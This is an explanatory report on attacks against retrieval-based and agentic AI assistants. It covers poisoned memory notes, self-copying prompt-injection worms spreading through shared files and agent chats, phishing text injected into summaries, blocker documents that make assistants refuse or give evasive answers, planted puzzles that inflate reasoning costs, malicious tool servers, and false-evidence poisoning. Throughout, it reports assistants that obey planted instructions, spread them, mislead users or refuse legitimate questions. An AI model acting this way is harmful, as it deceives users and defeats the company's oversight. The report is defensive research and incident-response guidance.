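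The saved rules lost their effect slowly, so waiting for a bad note to stop working is a poor plan. In a separate test, after four unrelated work sessions, the share of saved rules that Claude Code followed fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Finding the instruction and removing it

Poisoned notes seldom make an assistant behave strangely. In about 56% of Wang and colleagues' cases, the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no sign of trouble. An investigation is more likely to start with a wrong result, such as a payment to an unknown company.

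Staff can first repeat the request in a conversation that doesn't use memory, such as a temporary chat in ChatGPT. If the fault doesn't recur in several attempts, a saved note is the likely cause. If it does, they should look at the retrieved documents. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory software can summarise or rewrite text before storing it, so searching the memory for the planted wording may find nothing. The company therefore needs records that connect each note to its source.

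| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Searches, with the user, time and passages returned | Everyone whose assistant read the planted document |
| Notes saved, changed or deleted, with the conversation and source | Which notes came from that document |
| Notes loaded in each conversation | Which later answers a note may have affected |
| Tool calls and their arguments | What the assistant did |
| Web addresses the assistant requested | Whether it contacted a remote server |

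Scoring how trustworthy a note looks can't replace recording where it came from. Sunil and colleagues logged such scores, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash their system saved 82 records with a perfect score, 54 of them malicious.

The company also has to keep its logs long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days and a note first causes harm after 60, nobody can trace the note to the ticket. Breached.Company (2026) recommends logging the assistant's own requests separately from the user's, and reviewing the assistant's memory as carefully as scheduled tasks and app permissions, which attackers have long used to keep access to a system.

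Consumer products may offer few of these records. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot has auditing through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, but Copilot Personal didn't when Varonis tested Reprompt. The United Nations University (UNU) recommends that Copilot Personal users check their memory settings monthly. This can catch an obviously false note, but not one that resembles an ordinary preference.

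The order of the repairs matters. If Maria deletes the poisoned note while the ticket is still in the index, her next question about printers can write it again. A safer order is:

1. Switch off memory writing and outside access, and keep a copy of the logs, notes and conversations that the assistant can't read.
2. Delete the planted document from both its original location and the search index, along with any replies that quote it.
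3. Delete the notes that came from it, for every user whose assistant read it, and remove the affected conversations and summaries.
4. Block any outside address involved, and end open sessions so that no exchange with a server continues.
5. Ask the original question again in a new conversation, and check what the assistant retrieves and saves before switching everything back on.

Staff also need to check any documents the assistant wrote in the meantime, since it may have copied the instruction into them. Restoring the memory from a backup is quicker than checking each note, but it works only if the backup is older than the first poisoned note. The company can't know that without a record of when each note was saved.

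## Can injected instructions spread through the text an assistant writes?

An injected instruction can make an assistant copy it into whatever the assistant writes next. If a second assistant reads the copy and repeats it, the instruction can reach people and document stores the attacker can't access. Researchers have spread instructions this way across dozens of assistants in simulations. Whether an instruction would keep spreading inside a real company depends largely on where the assistants' text ends up, which is the part researchers have measured least.

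### What has to happen

A program that copies itself from one computer to the next is a worm. Injected text can behave like one if three stages follow each other:

| Stage | At the help desk | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text enters an answer | Maria asks about a paper jam, and the answer repeats lines from a planted ticket | Reading the ticket |
| Somebody or something saves the answer where software will index it | The assistant turns the answer into a wiki page, or Maria pastes it into one | Writing to the wiki |
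| Another assistant retrieves the saved text and repeats it | Tom asks about the same printer, and the lines go into an email that his assistant writes | Reading the wiki, and writing somewhere else that assistants search |

Each copy can have a wider audience than the last, so access rules on the original document may not limit who can read its copies. Only the help desk can read the ticket, but the assistant uses Maria's permissions to write the wiki page, which the whole company can read.

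Spread also depends on what the assistant copies. If the wiki page contains only the attacker's link, later assistants may repeat the link because it looks like useful information, but nothing instructs them to pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes this from infection, in which the copied text makes each reader copy it again, and argues that defences built into individual agents address only infection. An agent that repeats the link is correctly reporting what the page says, so there is no injected instruction for it to resist.

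### ChatGPhish: the attacker's words in the assistant's answer

Injected text can do harm even if it spreads no further than the assistant's answer. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, researchers added a few lines to ordinary web pages, including a software project's description on GitHub. A user opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers chose. In other versions, the answer displayed a QR code, or loaded an image that sent the reader's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer to the attacker's server.

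People have some practice at doubting emails, where they can check the sender and their company's mail filter may already have removed the worst messages. Here, the user had asked for the answer, and the first part of it was sound. The notice was formatted like the summary, with no label showing that it came from the web page. Permiso calls this a transfer of trust from the assistant to the page's author. The QR code also bypasses the computer's protections, because the address opens on a phone and the desktop browser never checks it. This explanation is reasonable, but Permiso demonstrated only what ChatGPT displayed and did not test how many people would click.

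OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report in April. It marked a more detailed report as not applicable, then later as a duplicate of one it already had. Permiso's timeline records no fix before publication. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

ChatGPhish was not a worm, because the assistant's summary stayed in one user's chat and contained the false notice but not the instructions that had produced it. If the user had pasted the summary into a wiki, the link would have spread without the instructions.

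### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) ran an early test of the whole cycle in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called their attack Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They built an email assistant that stored a user's messages, retrieved relevant ones and drafted new emails from them. The planted email contained text to make the model comply, an instruction to copy the whole passage into the draft, and an instruction to add private details from the user's other emails. When the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it, and the cycle could begin again.

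The stolen details went to whoever the user was writing to. The attacker didn't receive them and had no control over who did, so Cohen and colleagues describe the aim of this version as embarrassing people.

The main tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each containing 100 genuine emails and one planted email. Copying counted as a success only if the instructions appeared in the draft word for word, so the results could miss reworded copies that still worked. Theft counted as a success if the draft included even one private item from the retrieved emails. The combined success rate was the product of the rates for retrieval, copying and theft.

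With 20 emails in the context, the combined rate was about 20% when the assistant wrote replies or expanded a user's draft. It was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the planted email opened with a description of Enron and subject lines seldom mentioned the company.

Retrieval was the weak part of the attack. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the planted email 77% of the time with the best opening and 20% with a generic greeting, compared with about 70% for random selection. An assistant that retrieved 20 emails from a mailbox of several thousand would probably have found it far less often. An attacker could now do better by optimising the opening, as Chang and colleagues did in their retrieval tests.

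Cohen and colleagues tested how long a copy would last by passing it through 20 employees' assistants in turn. They put each draft directly into the next assistant's context along with ordinary emails, so the test assumed that the assistant would retrieve it. For contexts of 10 to 100 emails, more than 90% of drafts contained both an exact copy and private data until the 11th hop. That share fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on the context size. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64%.

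Larger contexts made the theft less accurate. In attacks that collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses returned were wrong when the context held ten emails, and 37% were wrong when it held 100. Often the model had invented an address from somebody's name.

All these models are obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. Much larger tests followed in 2026.

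### Newer models and shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the recent test that most closely resembles an office full of document assistants. It simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a private assistant running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. The assistants couldn't contact each other. They read and wrote reports, code and notes when their users asked, and the users shared these files with each other. One file in each group contained planted instructions.

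An assistant that read the file could save the attacker's goal in its persistent memory and include it in files it wrote later. It was also supposed to send each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the full instructions and returned the file. In the table, an assistant counts as affected if it saved the goal, even if it lost some of the instructions for spreading it.

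| Model | Assistants affected | Readers of an affected file who saved the goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Three conditions favored the attack: the researchers tuned its wording separately for each model, every assistant in a group used the same model, and OpenClaw let assistants send files to outside servers by default. Tuning for GPT-5.6 Luna took the researchers 4,002 trial jobs. They stopped tuning for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the attack reached a second hop about 20% of the time. The researchers expect a working attack to be more expensive, but not impossible, to find against stronger models.

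Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested agents that talk to each other in group chats. An affected agent sent messages to get another agent to add the instructions to its own configuration file, which that agent read every time it started. Over 2,250 trials with five models, the attack installed itself, ran and spread further 63% of the time, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The attacking agent could try three times, with up to eight messages each time. Counting only the first try, the rates were 22% to 62%. A planted document can't send follow-up messages if a model doesn't comply, so its success rate may be lower than even the first-try rates.

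In both studies, the attack didn't need models to copy a long text accurately. When Zhang and colleagues' agents recommended an add-on package that contained the instructions, the chain lasted an average of 4.8 hops out of a possible five. When the agents had to write the instructions out, it lasted 3.0, because each rewriting made them vaguer and less authoritative. A short pointer to a fixed copy is easier to pass on, but it also gives defenders a single address or package to block.

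Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to solve the rewriting problem by testing candidate texts against a model that summarised and paraphrased them. They report three hops across different agent programs, with no human action after the first message. They have withheld the product names and many details while the makers work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check much of this.

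Copied text can also change meaning as it spreads. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt and pass on. In some chains, the text kept spreading while the original idea faded. For example, a message about American dominance became one about the importance of Linux, which the agents ran on. In a separate test with a team of coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted an idea about AI ruling over humans, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models did not. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

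### When does the number of copies grow?

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For a planted document, it is the average number of new working copies that the document produces while it remains in the store:

R = queries × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, once retrieved) × P(saved to a shared place, once obeyed)

Here, "obeyed" means that the model writes a working copy of the instructions into its answer. Suppose employees ask 200 questions, and the three chances are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2. These are invented figures. The assistant retrieves the document ten times, copies the instructions three times, and 0.6 copies reach a shared place:

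R = 200 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6

Each generation is smaller than the last, so the spread dies out after an average of 1.5 new copies in total. If the attacker doubles the chance of retrieval to 0.1, R becomes 1.2 and the number of copies grows, to about six in the tenth generation on average. Doubling any other factor, such as the number of queries, has the same effect, so a planted document that stays in the store twice as long also doubles R.

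R is an average, so a chain can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If R is 1.2 and each copy spreads independently, a chain that starts from one document has about a 69% chance of dying out. If an attacker plants ten such documents, there is a 98% chance that at least one chain keeps growing.

The formula overstates growth inside a single store. Ten copies of a page about the same printer compete for the same few questions, so the tenth adds little. Growth continues only if the copies reach other subjects or other people's stores. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, larger simulations of 30 assistants showed a similar limit. Assistants affected early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but the average fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained.

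Researchers have measured some of the factors much better than others:

- **Queries.** A company can count these in its own logs.
- **Retrieval.** Chang and colleagues measured this for questions that the attacker had targeted, but the average over everything employees ask would be far lower. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read carried the attacker's goal.
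- **Obedience.** Many studies measure whether a model follows an instruction, but fewer check whether it writes out a working copy. Morris II did, for old models.
- **Saving to a shared place.** None of these studies measured how often real employees save or send what an assistant writes. The simulations fixed this in advance by scripting who wrote each file and who read it.

Published values of R therefore depend heavily on assumptions about contact. Zhang and colleagues get 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 by multiplying its 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts per cycle. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* shows that cutting the success rate tenfold does not lower R if each message reaches ten times as many readers.

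### What stops the spread

Requiring a person to approve each draft breaks the cycle if the person reads it. Morris II's drafts contained a block of strange instructions and a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could make the instructions invisible, but the private details would still show. A single added link would be easier to miss. The person also has to catch nearly every bad draft. If somebody sends 50 assistant-written emails to 50 people and one in five contains a copy of the instructions, the spread shrinks only if, on average, fewer than one of the ten bad drafts gets through. Files need the same check, since an assistant can save one before anybody reads it, as Copilot did in ReLeak.

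A company can also keep generated text out of the search index. At the help desk, this would mean not indexing wiki pages that the assistant created. This measure misses text that Maria pastes into a page under her own name, and assistant-written emails from other companies, which look like any other email. Cohen and colleagues suggest storing only mail from known senders, but a worm's later copies come from colleagues and regular contacts, who are known senders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an organisation can't see or control how an instruction travelled through somebody else's agents before it arrived.

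Cohen and colleagues' detector looks for the copying itself. It compares each draft with the emails in the context and raises an alarm if they are too alike. In their main test, it caught every copy and raised false alarms on 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and they didn't test it against an attacker who tries to avoid it. It would have less to match if the model reworded the text each time it passed it on, or if the text were only a short pointer to an outside server.

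For agents that can change their own settings, isolation worked better than restricting commands. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the attack's commands, the instructions still installed themselves in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%. Running the tools in a sandbox that discarded changes to the agent's configuration file stopped the spread completely. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files they could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

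Warning agents about attacks gave mixed results. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the most specific warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The first attack tried to win agents over to an idea, while the second posed as routine setup, which may be harder for a model to recognise from a general description.

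Affected files can keep injected instructions spreading long after the spread starts. In one simulation from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and these assistants passed the injected goal on to others. Across the larger simulations, 53% of affected assistants passed it to nobody, while the busiest 20% caused 69% of the spread. A help desk with limited time should therefore check its most widely read pages first.

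## How can one document block answers or make the assistant slow and costly?

A planted document can make the assistant decline a question that the company's own files answer, or make the model do far more work than the question requires. Security engineers call both denial of service. Either can do harm even if no data leaves the company and no copy of the document spreads.

In tests from 2026, single documents stopped GPT-5.2 from answering between 68% and 95% of the questions researchers targeted. Other single documents made models write up to 46 times as much while reasoning, usually with little effect on the answer. The extra reasoning often costs only a few cents per question, so a blocked answer will often do more harm than a slow one.

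### Blocking a chosen question

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this kind of attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. Their examples are a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries and an employee who wants to hide customers' complaints. At the help desk, a supplier could file a ticket that stops the assistant from answering questions about a fault in the supplier's printers.

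The attacker in the study can add one document to the store, edit it, question the assistant and read its answers. The attacker can't see or change the other documents and doesn't know which models the system uses, but does know the exact wording of the target question. Knowing the wording is realistic where staff use the assistant to fill in standard questionnaires.

A blocker document has two parts, like the planted texts in Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests. The retrieval part is a copy of the question. The jamming part has to make the model decline to answer even though most passages in the context are genuine. The intended refusals imitate three ordinary reasons for not answering: the context lacks the information, the answer could be harmful, or the answer could be false or misleading.

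They built the jamming part in three ways:

1. **Instruction.** The text orders the model to disregard the other passages and give the chosen refusal.
2. **Text from another model.** The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the refusal, and asked for about 30 words that would lead from one to the other. They adapted this method from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers. Most of the results contained no instruction and simply described the answer as uncertain or undisclosed.
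3. **Trial and error.** A program starts with 50 exclamation marks, picks one position at random and tries 32 different tokens there. It asks the assistant the question with each version in the store, and keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the chosen refusal. Then it picks another position.

Trial and error took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions, and 21 minutes of computing with the smaller models. The resulting text is mostly gibberish. An outsider would struggle to do this to a real help desk, because the assistant would have to index each new version of the ticket and answer thousands of nearly identical questions without anyone noticing.

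### How often it worked

Shafran and colleagues took 100 questions each from Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia documents) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web documents). They tested six open models with two embedding models, GTR-base and Contriever, and retrieved the top five passages for each question. A question counted as jammed if the assistant answered it before they added the blocker but not after.

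The blocker reached the top five results for its target question more than 97% of the time and never appeared for any other question. The table gives the share of Wikipedia questions jammed when the researchers used Contriever and imitated a lack of information.

| Model | Instruction | Text from GPT-4 Turbo | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
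| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

The plain instruction worked best here. But models were less willing to follow an instruction to claim that an answer would be harmful or false, and when the refusal cited a concern about false information, trial and error worked better than the instruction on four of the six models. Across all the combinations the researchers tried, trial and error blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of questions.

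Blockers made for one model seldom worked on another. On larger models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13% of questions. When the researchers ran the search directly against three commercial models, the resulting blockers jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ten questions are too few to compare the models.

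### Defences against the 2024 attack

A perplexity filter works well against the gibberish blockers produced by trial and error, which had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine passages. It works much less well against instructions and text from GPT-4 Turbo, which read like normal prose.

Rewording the user's question cut the success rate of blockers made by trial and error to between 2% and 16%. The search usually still returned the blocker for most of the reworded questions, so the gibberish's effect on the model must have depended on the question's exact wording. Even without an attack, between 5% and 14% of reworded questions lost an answer that the original had received, though nearly as many gained one.

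Retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced the blocker document's success rate from 66% to 51% with Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% with Vicuna 7B.

The researchers also used 20 questions to test two ways of training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. StruQ generally reduced the success of plain instructions but made trial-and-error blockers more successful in eight of nine tests. SecAlign, which also trains the model to avoid the responses an attacker wants, kept the success rate of both attacks at 20% or less.

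### Why a safer model can be easier to block

Shafran and colleagues compared models on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, and found that the model with the best overall score, Llama 2 7B, was also the easiest to jam. They explain that models score well on such benchmarks partly by being reluctant to produce anything unsafe. A blocker document that makes an ordinary question look unsafe exploits that reluctance.

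The ranking is weak evidence for this explanation, since it covers only three models and uses a different version of Mistral than the attack did. Another benchmark, SafetyBench, sometimes ranked Llama 2 7B as less safe than the others. Results from a newer attack support the explanation much better.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack that uses documents containing no gibberish and no instructions to the model. The documents attach an invented risk, such as a court order protecting somebody's identity, to the subject of a question. A model that treats the document as true refuses to answer because answering appears harmful or unlawful.

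The attacker prepares the document without interacting with the victim's system. One language model drafts it, along with some competing passages, and an embedding model checks that the draft ranks near the top. A second language model then tries to answer the question from all the passages. If that model can answer, the first one revises the draft. This process took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for the 2024 trial-and-error method.

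Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three collections. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 failed to answer questions it had answered before the attack. WDoS is an earlier attack that places an instruction inside a safety warning. The filter is Prompt-Guard, a classifier from Meta that checks new uploads for injected instructions.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) |
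|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (2024) | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| WDoS | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| WDoS, with the filter | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| TabooRAG | 76% | 69% | 95% |
| TabooRAG, with the filter | 73% | 68% | 76% |

Documents prepared against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, blocked answers to 83% of the Natural Questions set on GPT-5.2, more than the 78% on Llama itself. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse similar requests. One caution is that GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents and judged which answers were refusals, although people checked its judgments.

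The other defences tested gave uneven results. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate on MS MARCO from 69% to 44% but made almost no difference on the other datasets. A classifier trained to recognise fake news lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 54%. Various combinations of hybrid search and re-ranking left it between 76% and 90% on Natural Questions, partly because some of them ranked the planted document higher than plain embedding search did.

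The invented risk usually refers to a specific file or event, so a company could check whether that file or event exists. Checking is practical for a claim about the company's own legal department but much harder for one about a foreign court.

### Blocking a whole subject

A blocker document made for one question affects few people, but *Phantom* (2024), by Chaudhari and colleagues, describes an attack that targets every question containing a chosen word. With trigger words such as "basketball" and "disney", the attack made Vicuna 7B refuse to answer 93% to 96% of the time.

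Shafran and colleagues object that the attacker must know both the embedding model and the language model, because Phantom optimises its text against each of them. For refusals, a plain instruction can replace the part optimised against the language model, so knowing the embedding model matters more. The choice of embedding model is not always secret, since many companies use one of a few popular ones.

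For BadRAG, another attack from 2024, Xue and colleagues wrote documents by hand stating that the retrieved material is private. Shafran and colleagues report that the attacker needs enough of these documents to dominate the search results, and that a single one was completely ineffective in their tests.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Documents needed | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
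| Trial and error | The exact question, and the assistant's answer to each version | One | One question |
| Phantom | The embedding model and, for the full attack, the language model | One | Questions containing a chosen word |
| BadRAG | The questions to target, but not the language model's parameters | Enough to dominate the results | The targeted questions |
| TabooRAG | The question | One | One question |

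### Why a false refusal is hard to notice

An employee who gets a wrong phone number finds out by dialling it, but a refusal gives them nothing to check. Assistants decline questions often enough that another refusal isn't surprising. The employee doesn't know that the files contain an answer, so they ask a colleague and probably don't report a fault.

The company's statistics may not reveal a blocker either. Suppose the help desk's assistant receives 2,000 questions a week and normally declines 5% of them, or 100. If four employees ask a question that a blocker affects, the count rises to 104, but it commonly varies by ten in either direction by chance. The software also records no error, because the assistant did respond.

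Automatically comparing the wording of answers is also unreliable. Shafran and colleagues found that many jammed answers were more similar to the genuine answer than to the refusal the attack was meant to produce. In one, the assistant wrote at length about a television series before declining to give the number of seasons. Its response had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the genuine answer and 0.34 to the intended refusal. Li and colleagues tried a second check on whether each refusal was justified, but it barely reduced TabooRAG's success because the planted document had supplied a believable justification.

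In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) consider open refusals easy to spot, because software can search for phrases such as "I don't know". That is fair if the operator is already looking for refusals. Their attack, DEJA, produces "soft failures", which are fluent, on-topic answers that never settle the question. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the assistant discusses the song and mentions conflicts between sources that the attacker invented, but doesn't commit to an answer.

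DEJA caused soft failures for 80% to 98% of questions and open refusals for less than 15%. These results come from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are old, small models. Another language model scored how useful each answer was. Retrieving more passages didn't help. Mistral's failure rate rose from 86% with four passages to 92% with ten. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues expect users to blame gaps in the documents rather than an attack, which seems likely, but they didn't test this on users.

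A company can check for both kinds of failure by regularly asking questions whose answers it knows are in the files. If the assistant fails on one, staff can repeat the question several times, leaving out a different retrieved passage each time. If the answer returns when one passage is left out, that passage is probably the blocker. None of these studies tested this method, and it could fail if the attacker had planted several blocking passages.

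### Making the model think longer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for these reasoning tokens but often hide them from users. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by planting a distracting puzzle in text the model will read. The planted text also includes a reason to solve the puzzle and an instruction to leave almost no trace of the solution in the answer. The model works through the puzzle and then answers the user's question as usual.

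A simple puzzle can make a model use more tokens than a difficult one. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a simple Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that models go back and start again more often when a puzzle has many small steps that they can check. Most of the tests used Markov decision processes, which are exercises in choosing the best action at each stage of a partly random process.

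The table shows the results for OpenAI's o1, now an old model.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens without the puzzle | With the puzzle | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (general facts) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91%, then 95% |
| SQuAD (questions about a short text) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100%, then 100% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 74%, then 72% |

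The puzzle took roughly 7,000 tokens each time. The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because o1 needed very little reasoning for SQuAD without the puzzle.

Across nine models, accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The largest drop was from 80% to 66%, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries. In coding agents, the attack increased reasoning by up to 12.7 times, but the finished programs still passed all their tests. The researchers put the puzzle directly into the model's context, so these figures don't account for retrieval.

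In a 2026 revision of the paper, Kumar and colleagues add newer models and conclude that these are more vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These two figures don't establish that, because a newer model may also reason for longer without an attack.

An attacker can make a model reason longer without a puzzle, by planting a passage that contradicts itself. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one such passage per question, and the search returned it every time. The passage states how many of its own statements are true, but its evidence supports a different number, and the model keeps trying to reconcile the two. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, GPT-5.1's reasoning rose from 447 tokens to 3,376, and reasoning by Qwen-Plus, a commercial Chinese model, rose from 2,252 to 55,665.

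All five models in that study became more accurate under attack, which would give users even less reason to complain. Accuracy probably rose because the planted passage included the correct number among its conflicting claims.

Despite these multiples, the added cost per answer is small. On FreshQA, OverThink's puzzle added about 3,000 tokens to each of GPT-5's answers. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote, this comes to three cents per answer, or $30 if a thousand questions retrieve the puzzle. The delay may matter more. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5's extra reasoning takes half a minute, and Qwen-Plus's takes nearly nine minutes.

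Three products that detect injected instructions flagged none of OverThink's puzzles. When GPT-4o removed irrelevant text before the model read the page, puzzles tailored to the page no longer caused extra reasoning, but accuracy fell by roughly half because GPT-4o also removed useful information. Against the contradictory passages, a token budget in the prompt reduced GPT-5.1's increase from 7.6 times to 2.1 times.

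Some providers also let developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Kumar and colleagues recommend basing this setting on the user's question alone, since planted text could otherwise make an easy question look hard.

### A tool that withholds its result

An attacker who controls a tool can cause much larger increases. Many assistants connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that keeps the names and functions of a genuine tool but delays its result. Each reply contains an instruction to call the tool again and include a long list of numbers, presented as a normal part of the procedure. After the last call, the server returns the correct result.

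To do this, an attacker has to operate or take over a tool that the company connects to its assistant, so somebody who can only file a ticket can't do it.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulated agent on two collections of tool-use tasks. The models wrote between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which normally needed only 87 tokens, and the smallest was 66-fold.

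The user's task usually still succeeded. Depending on the model and collection, between 76% and 96% of requests ended with both a long series of calls and a correct result. These rates were 2 to 19 percentage points below the success rates without an attack. Some of that gap may come from requests in which the attack failed and the task succeeded.

The long exchanges also slowed other people's requests. They filled the memory that the processors use to hold context, and unrelated work on the same machines ran at about half speed. A company that runs its own models would be directly affected. Monitors that look for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the exchanges, which is unsurprising because long lists of numbers aren't unsafe.

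### What thirty turns cost

Long exchanges are expensive because the software sends the model the entire history again at every turn. If every turn adds t tokens, the number that the model processes over n turns is

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

With 30 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the total is 1,000 × 30 × 31 ÷ 2, or 465,000 tokens. Only 30,000 of them are new, and the model has already processed the other 435,000. Doubling the turns to 60 nearly quadruples the total, to 1.83 million.

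A limit on turns therefore saves more than its size suggests:

| Limit | Turns completed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 465,000 |
| 20 turns | 20 | 210,000 |
| 10 turns | 10 | 55,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 13 | 91,000 |

Cutting the turns by two-thirds removes 88% of the tokens. Many providers also charge less for text they have recently processed. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 30 turns cost as much as 73,500 new tokens. The total cost still grows faster than the number of turns.

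Zhou and colleagues tested caps on tokens and tool calls. The caps held down the maximum cost, but the attack still worked on most models by using up as much of the allowance as it could. If the software stops an exchange before the malicious tool releases its result, the employee gets no answer instead of a slow one. Limits can also block legitimate work, since an employee whose task needs 15 turns can't finish it under a limit of ten.

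A limit on each conversation doesn't cap the total bill. A hundred affected conversations that each stop at 91,000 tokens still use 9.1 million. A daily limit for the whole company would cap the bill, but once the attack used it up, the assistant would stop working for everyone until the next day. It is safer to combine a limit per conversation with an alert when questions on one subject use far more tokens than usual, so that staff can look for a passage or tool those conversations have in common.

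## How can one document make the assistant give a wrong answer?

A planted document can replace an answer with a false one instead of blocking it. For example, a user who asks for a phone number may be given the attacker's. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) added one document of at most 100 words per question to large document stores. Between 31% and 94% of the answers then contained the false answer they had chosen, depending on the model and the collection of questions.

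### Instructions and falsehoods

An attacker can get a false phone number into an answer by planting an instruction to give that number regardless of what else the model has read. The attacker can also plant text that states the false number as fact, as a wiki page would, and the model treats it as evidence and repeats it. Tran and colleagues call the planting of misleading evidence corpus poisoning and treat it separately from prompt injection.

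A model that repeats a planted falsehood is relying on the documents over its own memory, which is what RAG is designed for. It is not treating text in a document as a request from its user. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text therefore does little against falsehoods, and a filter that looks for commands may find none.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared plain planted instructions with CorruptRAG, their attack that plants one text describing the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of the plain instructions, and only 6% of those attacks succeeded. The detector caught 10% of the CorruptRAG texts while wrongly flagging 20% of harmless ones, which is worse than guessing, and CorruptRAG still succeeded more than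 90% of the time.

### PoisonedRAG

Much of this research builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which tested an attack on models that are now obsolete. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants text in the store without being able to see its contents or query the assistant's model. The search has to return the planted text, just as it would a planted instruction, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. The model must also give the false answer when the planted text is the only thing in its context, which they call the generation condition.

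The simplest version of the attack puts a copy of the question in front of about 30 words of false evidence written by GPT-4. Zou and colleagues tested the evidence by giving a model only that text and asking the question. If the model didn't give the false answer, GPT-4 wrote another text. It needed fewer than three attempts on average.

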